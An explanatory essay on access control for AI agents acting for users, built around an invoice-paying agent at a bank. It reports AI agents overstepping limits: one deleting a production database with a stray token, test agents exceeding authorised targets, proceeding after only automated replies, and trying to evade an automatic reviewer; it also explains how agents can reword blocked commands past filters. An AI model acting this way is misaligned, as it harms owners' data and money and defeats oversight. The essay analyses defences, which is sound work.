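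Railway confirmed the central facts in a company post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes there that the agent found a token on the user's machine, which gave access to the whole account, and used it to delete a production volume. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make clear which to choose, so Railway and Crane largely agree on that point. The post also repeats that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. Railway could see the deletion request in its own system, but it presumably had to rely on Crane for what the agent was trying to do.

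Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). heise online's article describes the situation before the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

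Much of the coverage concerned the agent's "confession", its written answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the agent as saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. This answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. It does show that the model could identify a better response when asked.

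The credential mismatch was the only refusal the agent met. Railway's programming interface then accepted a valid token, just as it would have from an ordinary program. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there too. The delay gives the owner time to undo a deletion, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a stray token.

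### Measured rates for newer models

Developers publish some test results in system cards, which describe how they evaluated a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, reported some increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, but not enough to affect Anthropic's decision to release it. Anthropic later reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions by Claude Opus 4.8, and less self-initiated risky behaviour by Claude Sonnet 5 than by Sonnet 4.6.

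OpenAI gives more specific figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Earlier that summer, agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none.

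The system card also covers a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks inside the company. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol and made no attempts to get around an automatic reviewer, while Sol's rate of such attempts was 5%.

These are the developer's own tests, and a zero in one of them doesn't guarantee a zero elsewhere. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

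The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra did exceed its assignment in a different test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra acted against simulated targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they prohibited internet access. The explicit limit reduced the rate about thirtyfold, a much stronger effect than Munirathinam's stop notices had on older OpenAI models.

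The institute also examined runs it had selected as more likely to produce such behaviour. Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of them, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Asking for permission protects the owner only if the agent waits for an answer from a person with the authority to give it. If Dana's agent emails her for approval while she is on holiday, her automatic reply doesn't count as approval.

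### Comparison with employees

People work around access rules too. An employee whose login fails may borrow a colleague's, and someone who can't send a large file through the approved system may use a personal email account. It would be useful to know whether agents do this more often than people do.

Abdelwahab argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He offers no data for this claim. The experiments by Munirathinam and by Ma and colleagues tested only language models, so they can't support it either. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same task, the same refusal and the same ways around it. It would also have to reproduce the risks an employee faces for breaking a rule, such as losing her job.

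Survey results for employees would be hard to compare with the figures for agents, because a survey might measure the share of employees who broke a rule in the past year, while the experiments measure the share of runs in which an agent broke one. Suppose an employee is refused access once a month and gets around a tenth of those refusals. She breaks the rules about once a year. An agent that is refused 20 times a day and gets around only 1% of refusals breaks them about once every five days, so it commits many more violations even though it is a tenth as likely to get around any given refusal.

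The evidence shows that some agents continue without authority often enough for a service to plan for it. It doesn't establish that agents follow access rules less than employees do.

### What happens after a denial

A service that expects to refuse agents regularly has to decide what they should do next. In AC4A, the access control system described earlier, Sharma and Grossman treat denials as a normal part of an agent's work and offer four modes for handling them.

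| Mode | What happens after a denial | Who can extend the agent's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | The agent requests the missing permission and, where possible, shows the user which access the system denied | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the blocked resource, or asks how to proceed | The user |
| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission, which takes effect only if the user approves | The user |
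| YOLO | A language model drafts the permission and grants it, and the agent retries until it succeeds | A language model |

Ask and Skip are the most secure when the user also writes the permissions herself. Infer saves her that work, but somebody could manipulate the model that drafts them, for instance with planted instructions. A user who approves every draft out of habit would end up with something close to YOLO. Sharma and Grossman say that YOLO provides no security beyond a record of the permissions the agent gained, and recommend it only for experiments or where a later audit is enough.

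AC4A sets the mode through the agent's standing instructions, so an agent in Skip mode might ignore them and repeat the request, as the older models ignored a notice to stop. The system would refuse the request each time, except in YOLO mode.

### Whether to give the reason

Sharma and Grossman's system tells an agent what access it was denied. Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue in *KAIJU* for withholding this information. In their system, a language model plans the work and separate software decides which steps to allow. If the software blocks a step, it reports only that the step failed, so the model can't distinguish a prohibition from an ordinary fault.

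Guerin and Guerin argue that giving a reason for a refusal shows the model where the limit lies. If the system reports that it blocked a command for matching a file-deletion pattern, the model can reword the command until it no longer matches. Someone who has taken over the agent could do the same. They cite research by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

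Those 12 defences relied on training, prompts or filters around the model, whereas a scope check relies on the token's scope, which the agent can't change by rewording its request. Guerin and Guerin's experiments compared speed and task completion, but also didn't measure whether hiding the reason reduces violations.

Hiding the reason also has drawbacks. An agent that doesn't know it lacks permission can't ask for it or tell Dana what is wrong, and it may treat the prohibition as a fault to work around. When a step fails in KAIJU, the software has a model plan a replacement, which may use the same tool with different inputs or a different tool. Every replacement has to pass the same check, so this is safe if the check is complete, but a clear refusal still leads to a series of further attempts.

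In tests of a gate built by Ma and colleagues, guidance raised completion for some models without reducing protection. This is the best evidence that explanations help, but it isn't a clean test of giving reasons, because the guidance also suggested acceptable ways to proceed. Explanations also have limits. In the earlier runs without a gate, agents often continued after an accurate message about the failure.

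How much Dana's bank tells an agent about a refusal should depend on what the agent could do with the reason. If the bank explains that the token covers only ordinary transfers and that Dana can grant more access, the agent can make an ordinary transfer or ask her, and neither gets around the rule. But suppose the bank blocks a payment as possible fraud because it exceeds £2,000 and goes to a payee added that day. An agent that knows this could avoid the block by sending £1,999 or waiting until tomorrow, so the bank should refuse without telling the agent why and send the details to Dana.

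Even in a plain refusal, the bank can state whether trying again could help without revealing anything about a fraud rule. It should put this in a fixed code so that the agent's software can block further attempts itself. A sentence at the end of a long response may go unread, as Munirathinam's notices did.

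## Giving the agent its own credentials

When Dana's agent signs in as Dana, the bank can't distinguish between them. Any limit it sets for the agent also applies to her, and it can't tell her why it blocked a payment while keeping the reason from the agent. The bank could instead attach the four controls to a separate credential that only the agent uses.

### The case for each arrangement

On a shared account, each control has a single setting for both Dana and the agent, who use the account differently. Dana uses two devices and sometimes mistypes her password. The agent may start each session from an empty browser, never mistypes, and can send hundreds of requests while she reads one page. If the agent has its own credential, the bank can allow Dana five devices and ten failed sign-ins, and the agent one key and fewer failures. The bank can also revoke the agent's access without interrupting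 hers.

Separate credentials also make records clearer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August 2026 post that warned against static tokens, argues that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability. These gaps matter most for payments and health records, where the parties need evidence that stops someone from later denying an action. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also advises customers to keep agents' permissions separate from people's.

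*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also proposes tying an agent's identity to its software. Each agent would get a short-lived identity with verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, and services would check those claims at every critical operation. If the developer replaced the model behind Dana's agent, the bank would find out at the next payment. That would help with what the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organization, calls "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*).

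The main argument for using Dana's account is that the agent can already use almost any site where she can sign in, even if the site's owner hasn't planned for agents. NIST concedes that separate identities are harder to arrange for consumer services, because a firm has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passkey standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage. If the bank has no way to register an agent, Dana must either share her access or pay the invoices herself.

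An agent with its own credential is also easier to refuse. A bank that can recognize agents can block them all, including those that customers have authorized, while an agent that logs in as Dana gets in. Somebody also has to manage the extra credentials. If each agent has a separate key for each service, an employee who runs three agents on ten services has 30 keys. Kantara's list of risks includes identities that remain after an agent is retired and dormant credentials that an intruder could use.

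Where a service supports separate credentials for an agent, the case for using them is stronger than the case for sharing, because device limits, second factors, revocation and lockout all work badly when one setting has to fit both the person and the agent. But the organizations that recommend separate credentials base their argument on principle and on past failures of shared credentials, and don't offer measurements comparing the two approaches.

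### Registering an agent

Ganesan presents a full design, the Agent Authenticator, which gives an agent something close to a passkey. An ordinary passkey needs a human gesture every time, so an agent can't operate one alone. In Ganesan's design, a separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, never gives them to the agent, and decides whether to sign each request. A third program, the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections.

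Dana would register her agent with the bank as follows.

1. The runtime asks the bank to register the agent, and the bank replies with a random value.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this bank alone. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement about how the hardware protects the private key, which covers the bank's random value.
3. The authenticator shows Dana a draft mandate in plain language, on the same computer or on her phone. The mandate sets out what the agent may do, and she signs it with her own passkey.
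4. The bank checks the attestation, her signature and the mandate. It then stores the agent's public key as a separate credential linked to her account.

The mandate for the invoice agent might contain the following.

```
agent            = fingerprint of the agent's key for this bank
service          = bank.example
allowed          = read this month's transactions; pay suppliers
needs approval   = any account number not on the supplier list
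pass to others   = no
key protection   = dedicated hardware or better
expires          = 31 January 2027
```

The agent can't extend these terms, because any change to the mandate would invalidate Dana's signature. If she let the agent pass work to a helper, the helper's mandate could only be narrower. It couldn't add a service or an action, last longer, or allow weaker protection for the key.

The line on key protection refers to a scale of four levels, which spares the bank from learning every manufacturer's attestation format.

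| Level | Where the agent's key is |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | In ordinary software |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or replaced by a cloud platform's identity for the program |
| 2 | In a dedicated security chip, on a computer whose other software is not isolated |
| 3 | In protected hardware that also isolates and measures the agent's code |

A developer's laptop would typically reach level 2. Level 3 requires a cloud service that can run programs in such protected hardware. The service releases the key only if the agent's environment matches an expected measurement, so somebody who tampered with the software image would not get the key.

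### Paying an invoice under the mandate

When the agent wants to pay Hartley Paper, it asks the authenticator for a signature.

1. The runtime supplies the bank's address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, so an invoice with a link to a fake bank can't obtain a usable signature.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this bank and this action, that it hasn't expired and that the key's protection is still good enough.
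3. If the mandate requires approval, the authenticator sends a summary of this one payment to Dana's phone. Her signature covers only that payment.
4. The authenticator signs the request with the agent's key.
5. The bank runs its own checks. It confirms among other things that nobody has revoked the credential, that the mandate allows the action, and that Dana's approval is attached if the action needs one.
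6. The bank issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key. A thief who copied the token could not use it.

The bank must also limit that token to the approved payment. If it issued a general payment token, the agent could make other payments until the token expired, which is the same weakness an ordinary step-up has.

The authenticator records every request it signs or refuses. Each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so deleting an entry later breaks the chain. Each signed request also includes the latest digest, which the bank keeps. If Dana's firm disputes a payment, the bank can check the firm's log against the digests it kept. An administrator could still switch the authenticator off, but the gap in its regular signals would reveal this.

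To stop the agent, Dana's firm revokes the agent's credential at the bank or at the identity provider. The authenticator subscribes to the provider's security notices and destroys the matching keys when a revocation notice arrives. Dana's passkey and laptop keep working because they are not part of the agent's credential. A failed attestation or a broken chain of records also revokes the credential automatically.

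### Limits of the design

Ganesan has not built a full Agent Authenticator, so there are no measurements of its speed, reliability or ease of use. His security analysis is informal, and he plans to check it with a tool that searches for flaws in protocols. He also compared the design with five past incidents of his choosing and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one, the 2025 attack on the software tool Nx, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If the keys could never leave a chip, the packages would have had much less to collect. These judgments are plausible, but they are the designer's own.

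He states several other limits. Hardware prevents someone from copying a key, but most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator refuses programs it didn't launch, but anyone with administrator access can defeat that check. Attestations could let services track a device across sites. People may approve prompts without reading them. The design also needs identity providers and services to accept it, and its users have to trust the hardware makers.

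Cloud agents pose another problem because their credentials last for one task. Dana's agent runs four sessions a day. If each session counts as a task and needs a new registration, she would have to sign four mandates a day on top of any approvals. She could instead sign one longer-lasting mandate that lets the software create a narrower one for each session, but attackers would then target the longer-lasting mandate.

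If a service supports none of this, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token through an intermediary and hide it from the agent. But this gives the service no new way to distinguish the agent from Dana.

### NIST's tenets and products in use

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026; summarized in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Each agent should have an identity separate from those of its user and the systems it serves, and the firm should be able to tell who launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

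The Agent Authenticator's design meets most of these requirements. The agent has its own key, which the bank links to Dana. Her mandate limits the agent, and the authenticator that enforces the mandate runs outside the model. NIST presents the tenets as a starting blueprint, to be applied according to risk, and says that current standards and technology don't meet all of them.

Biometric Update gives the example of a "confused deputy", a program tricked by someone without authority into using its own authority on their behalf. According to the tenets, solving this problem takes a combination of delegation, narrow permissions, a policy separate from the model, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

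The tenets grew out of more basic questions. In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a firm might identify them. NIST received over 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, said at a conference that the standards are normally much more mature when the agency begins such work. NIST plans to build examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

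Several companies already sell part of what the tenets describe. Ganesan cites Microsoft's service, which registers agents as identities in the Entra directory. Each agent has a sponsor, a person responsible for it, and the firm can apply conditional access rules, which decide when an identity may reach a resource. DigiCert issues agents credentials backed by certificates, and Cisco's Duo checks each tool call at a gateway. Ganesan knows of no product that ties an agent's key both to attested hardware and to a mandate signed with a passkey.

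A directory identity solves the problem of shared settings inside Dana's firm, since an administrator can disable the agent and leave Dana alone. It helps less with the other controls:

- **Second factors.** An agent has no fingerprint and no phone. A firm that requires a second factor from everyone must exempt the agent, accept a key or certificate in its place, or send the prompt to the sponsor. A sponsor who approves the agent's sign-in has approved none of its later payments.
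- **Devices.** Entra's default cap of 50 devices applies to each user. An agent with an identity of its own may act from a server that no user has registered, so the firm would have to limit its sessions or its operations directly.

The directory also has no authority outside the firm and the services that trust it. If Dana's bank accepts only its own customers' logins, her agent's identity in Entra doesn't help there.

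### Disclosure and detection

The bank can treat an agent separately only if it knows that it is dealing with one. The agent's software can disclose this, for instance with a registered key or a token that names both parties. Otherwise, the bank has to infer it.

A bank can look for signs of software in the way a visitor moves the pointer, the time between actions, or technical details of the browser. Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when agents are rare. Suppose that a bank has 100,000 sessions a day, of which agents start 1,000. Its detector recognizes 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people:

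agents flagged = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

people flagged = 0.01 × 99,000 = 990

More than half of the flagged sessions belong to people. If the bank blocked every flagged session, it would turn away 990 customers a day, perhaps including many whose password managers fill in forms at speeds typical of software. If it only asked for a second factor, it would delay each of those customers by a few seconds. As agents become more common, people make up a smaller share of the flagged sessions. If 20,000 of the 100,000 sessions came from agents, the same detector would flag 19,000 agents and 800 people.

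A detector might establish that software is filling in the payment form, but the bank most needs to know whether Dana authorized the software and which payments she allowed, and a detector can't establish either. Its accuracy may also fall when browsers or agents change, so a test on this year's agents is weak evidence of how well it will detect next year's. Detection is useful for deciding when to ask for more proof, but it is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do.

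Disclosure gives the bank better information, but developers need a reason to disclose their agents. If a bank refuses every agent that discloses itself, it shuts out honest developers while those who hide their agents keep access. NIST makes the related point that consumers will go on sharing their credentials unless the secure path is also the easy one. A bank could reward disclosure by offering registered agents something disguised ones can't get, such as a single approval for a whole batch or fewer interruptions for known suppliers.

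### Who may refuse an authorized agent

Even if Dana's agent discloses that it is an agent, and her mandate and its key are valid, the bank may not want to give it access. If the bank refuses, it isn't obvious whether its decision or Dana's should count.

The same disagreement reached a US court in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and that Perplexity disguised its activity as ordinary browsing. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should be able to do what the customer can. So even if the companies agreed that the agent had the customer's permission, they would still disagree about whether it also needed Amazon's.

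*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that an account holder should have a qualified right to choose a program to do what she may already do by hand. The program would act as her representative, within her existing rights, and she must be able to withdraw its permission. The right would not protect an agent that ignores revocation or request limits, or that gets around security checks. It also would not give the agent's developer any right of access without a user.

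A service may have good reasons to object to automated use, which can overload its systems, weaken the signals it uses to detect fraud, or expose other people's data. Automated use can also bypass advertising and the service's product rankings, which threatens the service's income more than anyone's safety. Zhang and Xu observe that the same technical restriction can protect both safety and income, so an outsider can't tell the motive from the restriction alone.

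Their economic argument uses a model in which a user, an agent's provider and a platform each decide how much money to invest before anyone knows the final terms. The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the three could join.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why the bank's power to refuse matters. Dana's firm would spend £1,200 of staff time setting up an agent that creates £3,000 of value. If the bank can refuse the agent, the value appears only when the firm, the provider and the bank all take part. Whoever joins last adds the full £3,000, and each party is last in a third of the possible joining orders, so each receives £1,000. The firm would lose £200, so it doesn't set up the agent. If the bank can't refuse, the firm and the provider can create the value without the bank's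 consent. They receive £1,500 each, and the firm gains £300 after its setup costs.

But a provider that nobody can refuse has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard would cost it £300 and prevent £500 of expected losses, £400 of which would fall on the bank and its other customers. The provider would spend £300 to save itself £100, so it would leave the safeguard out.

Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", under which a service must admit any agent that meets a verifiable standard but may refuse others. The standard would include requirements such as the user's authorization, revocability, auditable records and respect for request limits. In the example, the provider would now buy the £300 safeguard because it could otherwise lose its £1,500. Losses in their simulations are also smaller under certification than when either side has full control, though the simulations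 illustrate the model and don't estimate the effects of any real dispute.

In the model, control by the user does better when most of the value comes from her own effort and the agent's abilities, while control by the platform does better when the larger concern is harm to its infrastructure, to identity checks or to other people. An online shop may be closer to the first case and a bank to the second, so a bank could reasonably demand more from an agent than a shop could.

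Certification seems the best of the three arrangements, though much depends on who writes the standard. Large platforms could write a test that is too costly for small developers, and developers could write one that is too easy. A certificate also covers only what an inspector can verify in advance, such as whether an agent keeps records and obeys a revocation. It can't guarantee that the agent will recognize a forged invoice.

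### Settings for Dana's agent

Suppose the bank accepts registered agents and Dana has signed the mandate above. On an ordinary day, the agent pays 40 invoices totalling about £18,600. The bank could configure the four controls like this.

| Control | Setting | What it limits | What it leaves open | Burden on Dana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device cap | One key in protected hardware, outside Dana's own limit of five devices, and one session at a time | Copies of the agent that run side by side | The number and size of payments in that session | She registers the agent once, and again if it moves |
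| Second factor | Her passkey for any account number not on the supplier list, and for any payment that takes the day's total above £25,000 | Payments to accounts she has never approved | Wrong amounts and duplicates for known suppliers, within the day's total | About four prompts a day |
| Revocation | The bank checks the credential at every payment and again just before the money leaves. Other access ends after ten minutes or 50 requests | Payments and reading after somebody revokes access | Money already sent, data already read, and the time before anyone notices | She has to notice the fault and report it |
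| Lockout | The bank suspends the agent's key after five failed sign-ins or ten forbidden requests, and tells Dana | Repeated faults and attempts to exceed the mandate | Anything the agent does with valid permission | An occasional message, and a decision to restart the agent |

Separate credentials make most of these settings possible. On a shared account, a limit of one session would shut Dana out whenever the agent was working. Suspending the key after ten forbidden requests would be harsh for a person exploring a menu, but a program that keeps making such requests probably has a fault or has followed somebody else's instructions.

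A stranger who learns the agent's identifier could still trigger the lockout by sending bad signatures until the bank suspends the key. The agent would then be unable to pay the invoices, but Dana could sign in and pay them herself.

The daily limit only partly covers a gap in the second factor. If the agent misreads £412 as £4,120 for a supplier on the list, Dana sees no prompt because the account number is familiar. The day's payments would come to about £22,300, still below the £25,000 limit. A lower limit would catch this error but would also interrupt her on busy days. The bank could add a rule for payments well above a supplier's usual amount, though Dana would then see a few more prompts.

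### A forged invoice

An invoice for £2,400 arrives in Dana's mailbox under Hartley Paper's name. It looks like the earlier ones, except that the account number belongs to the forger. The agent reads the invoice and sends the bank a payment request.

1. The bank recognizes the agent's registered key and finds no other session open, so the device cap doesn't stop the payment.
2. The signature is correct at the first attempt. The count of failures stays at zero.
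3. Nobody has revoked the credential, because nobody has noticed anything wrong.
4. The mandate allows payments to suppliers, and the amount fits within the day's total. But the account number isn't on the supplier list, so the bank holds the payment and sends a prompt to Dana's phone.

Every credential in this sequence is valid. The agent hasn't exceeded its authority, and it is trying to do what Dana asked. Biometric Update reports that iProov, a company that sells identity checks, is concerned about a similar gap, where an agent presents a valid passkey but nobody has verified the specific purpose it is being used for. Only at the fourth check could a person notice the one wrong detail.

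Whether she sees it depends on the prompt, which the bank has to write rather than the agent. "Pay Hartley Paper £2,400?" shows a familiar supplier and a plausible sum. A better prompt would also show that the account number is new and include the one the bank used last time.

If Dana refuses, the bank can't make the payment because it has no signature for it. If she approves out of habit, the forger receives the £2,400, since binding her approval to the payment only ensures that the amount and recipient are the ones she approved. Revoking the agent's access afterwards wouldn't remove the cause, because Dana might have paid the same invoice by hand.

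To decide well, she needs to know whether Hartley Paper has moved its account, and that information isn't on her phone. She can ring the company and ask, using the number on an old invoice because the forger may have changed the one on the new invoice. The call might take five minutes, while an ordinary approval takes 20 seconds. If all four of the day's prompts needed a call, she would spend 20 minutes a day on the phone. The bank can reduce that by marking prompts where a known supplier's account number has changed, so she knows which calls matter most.
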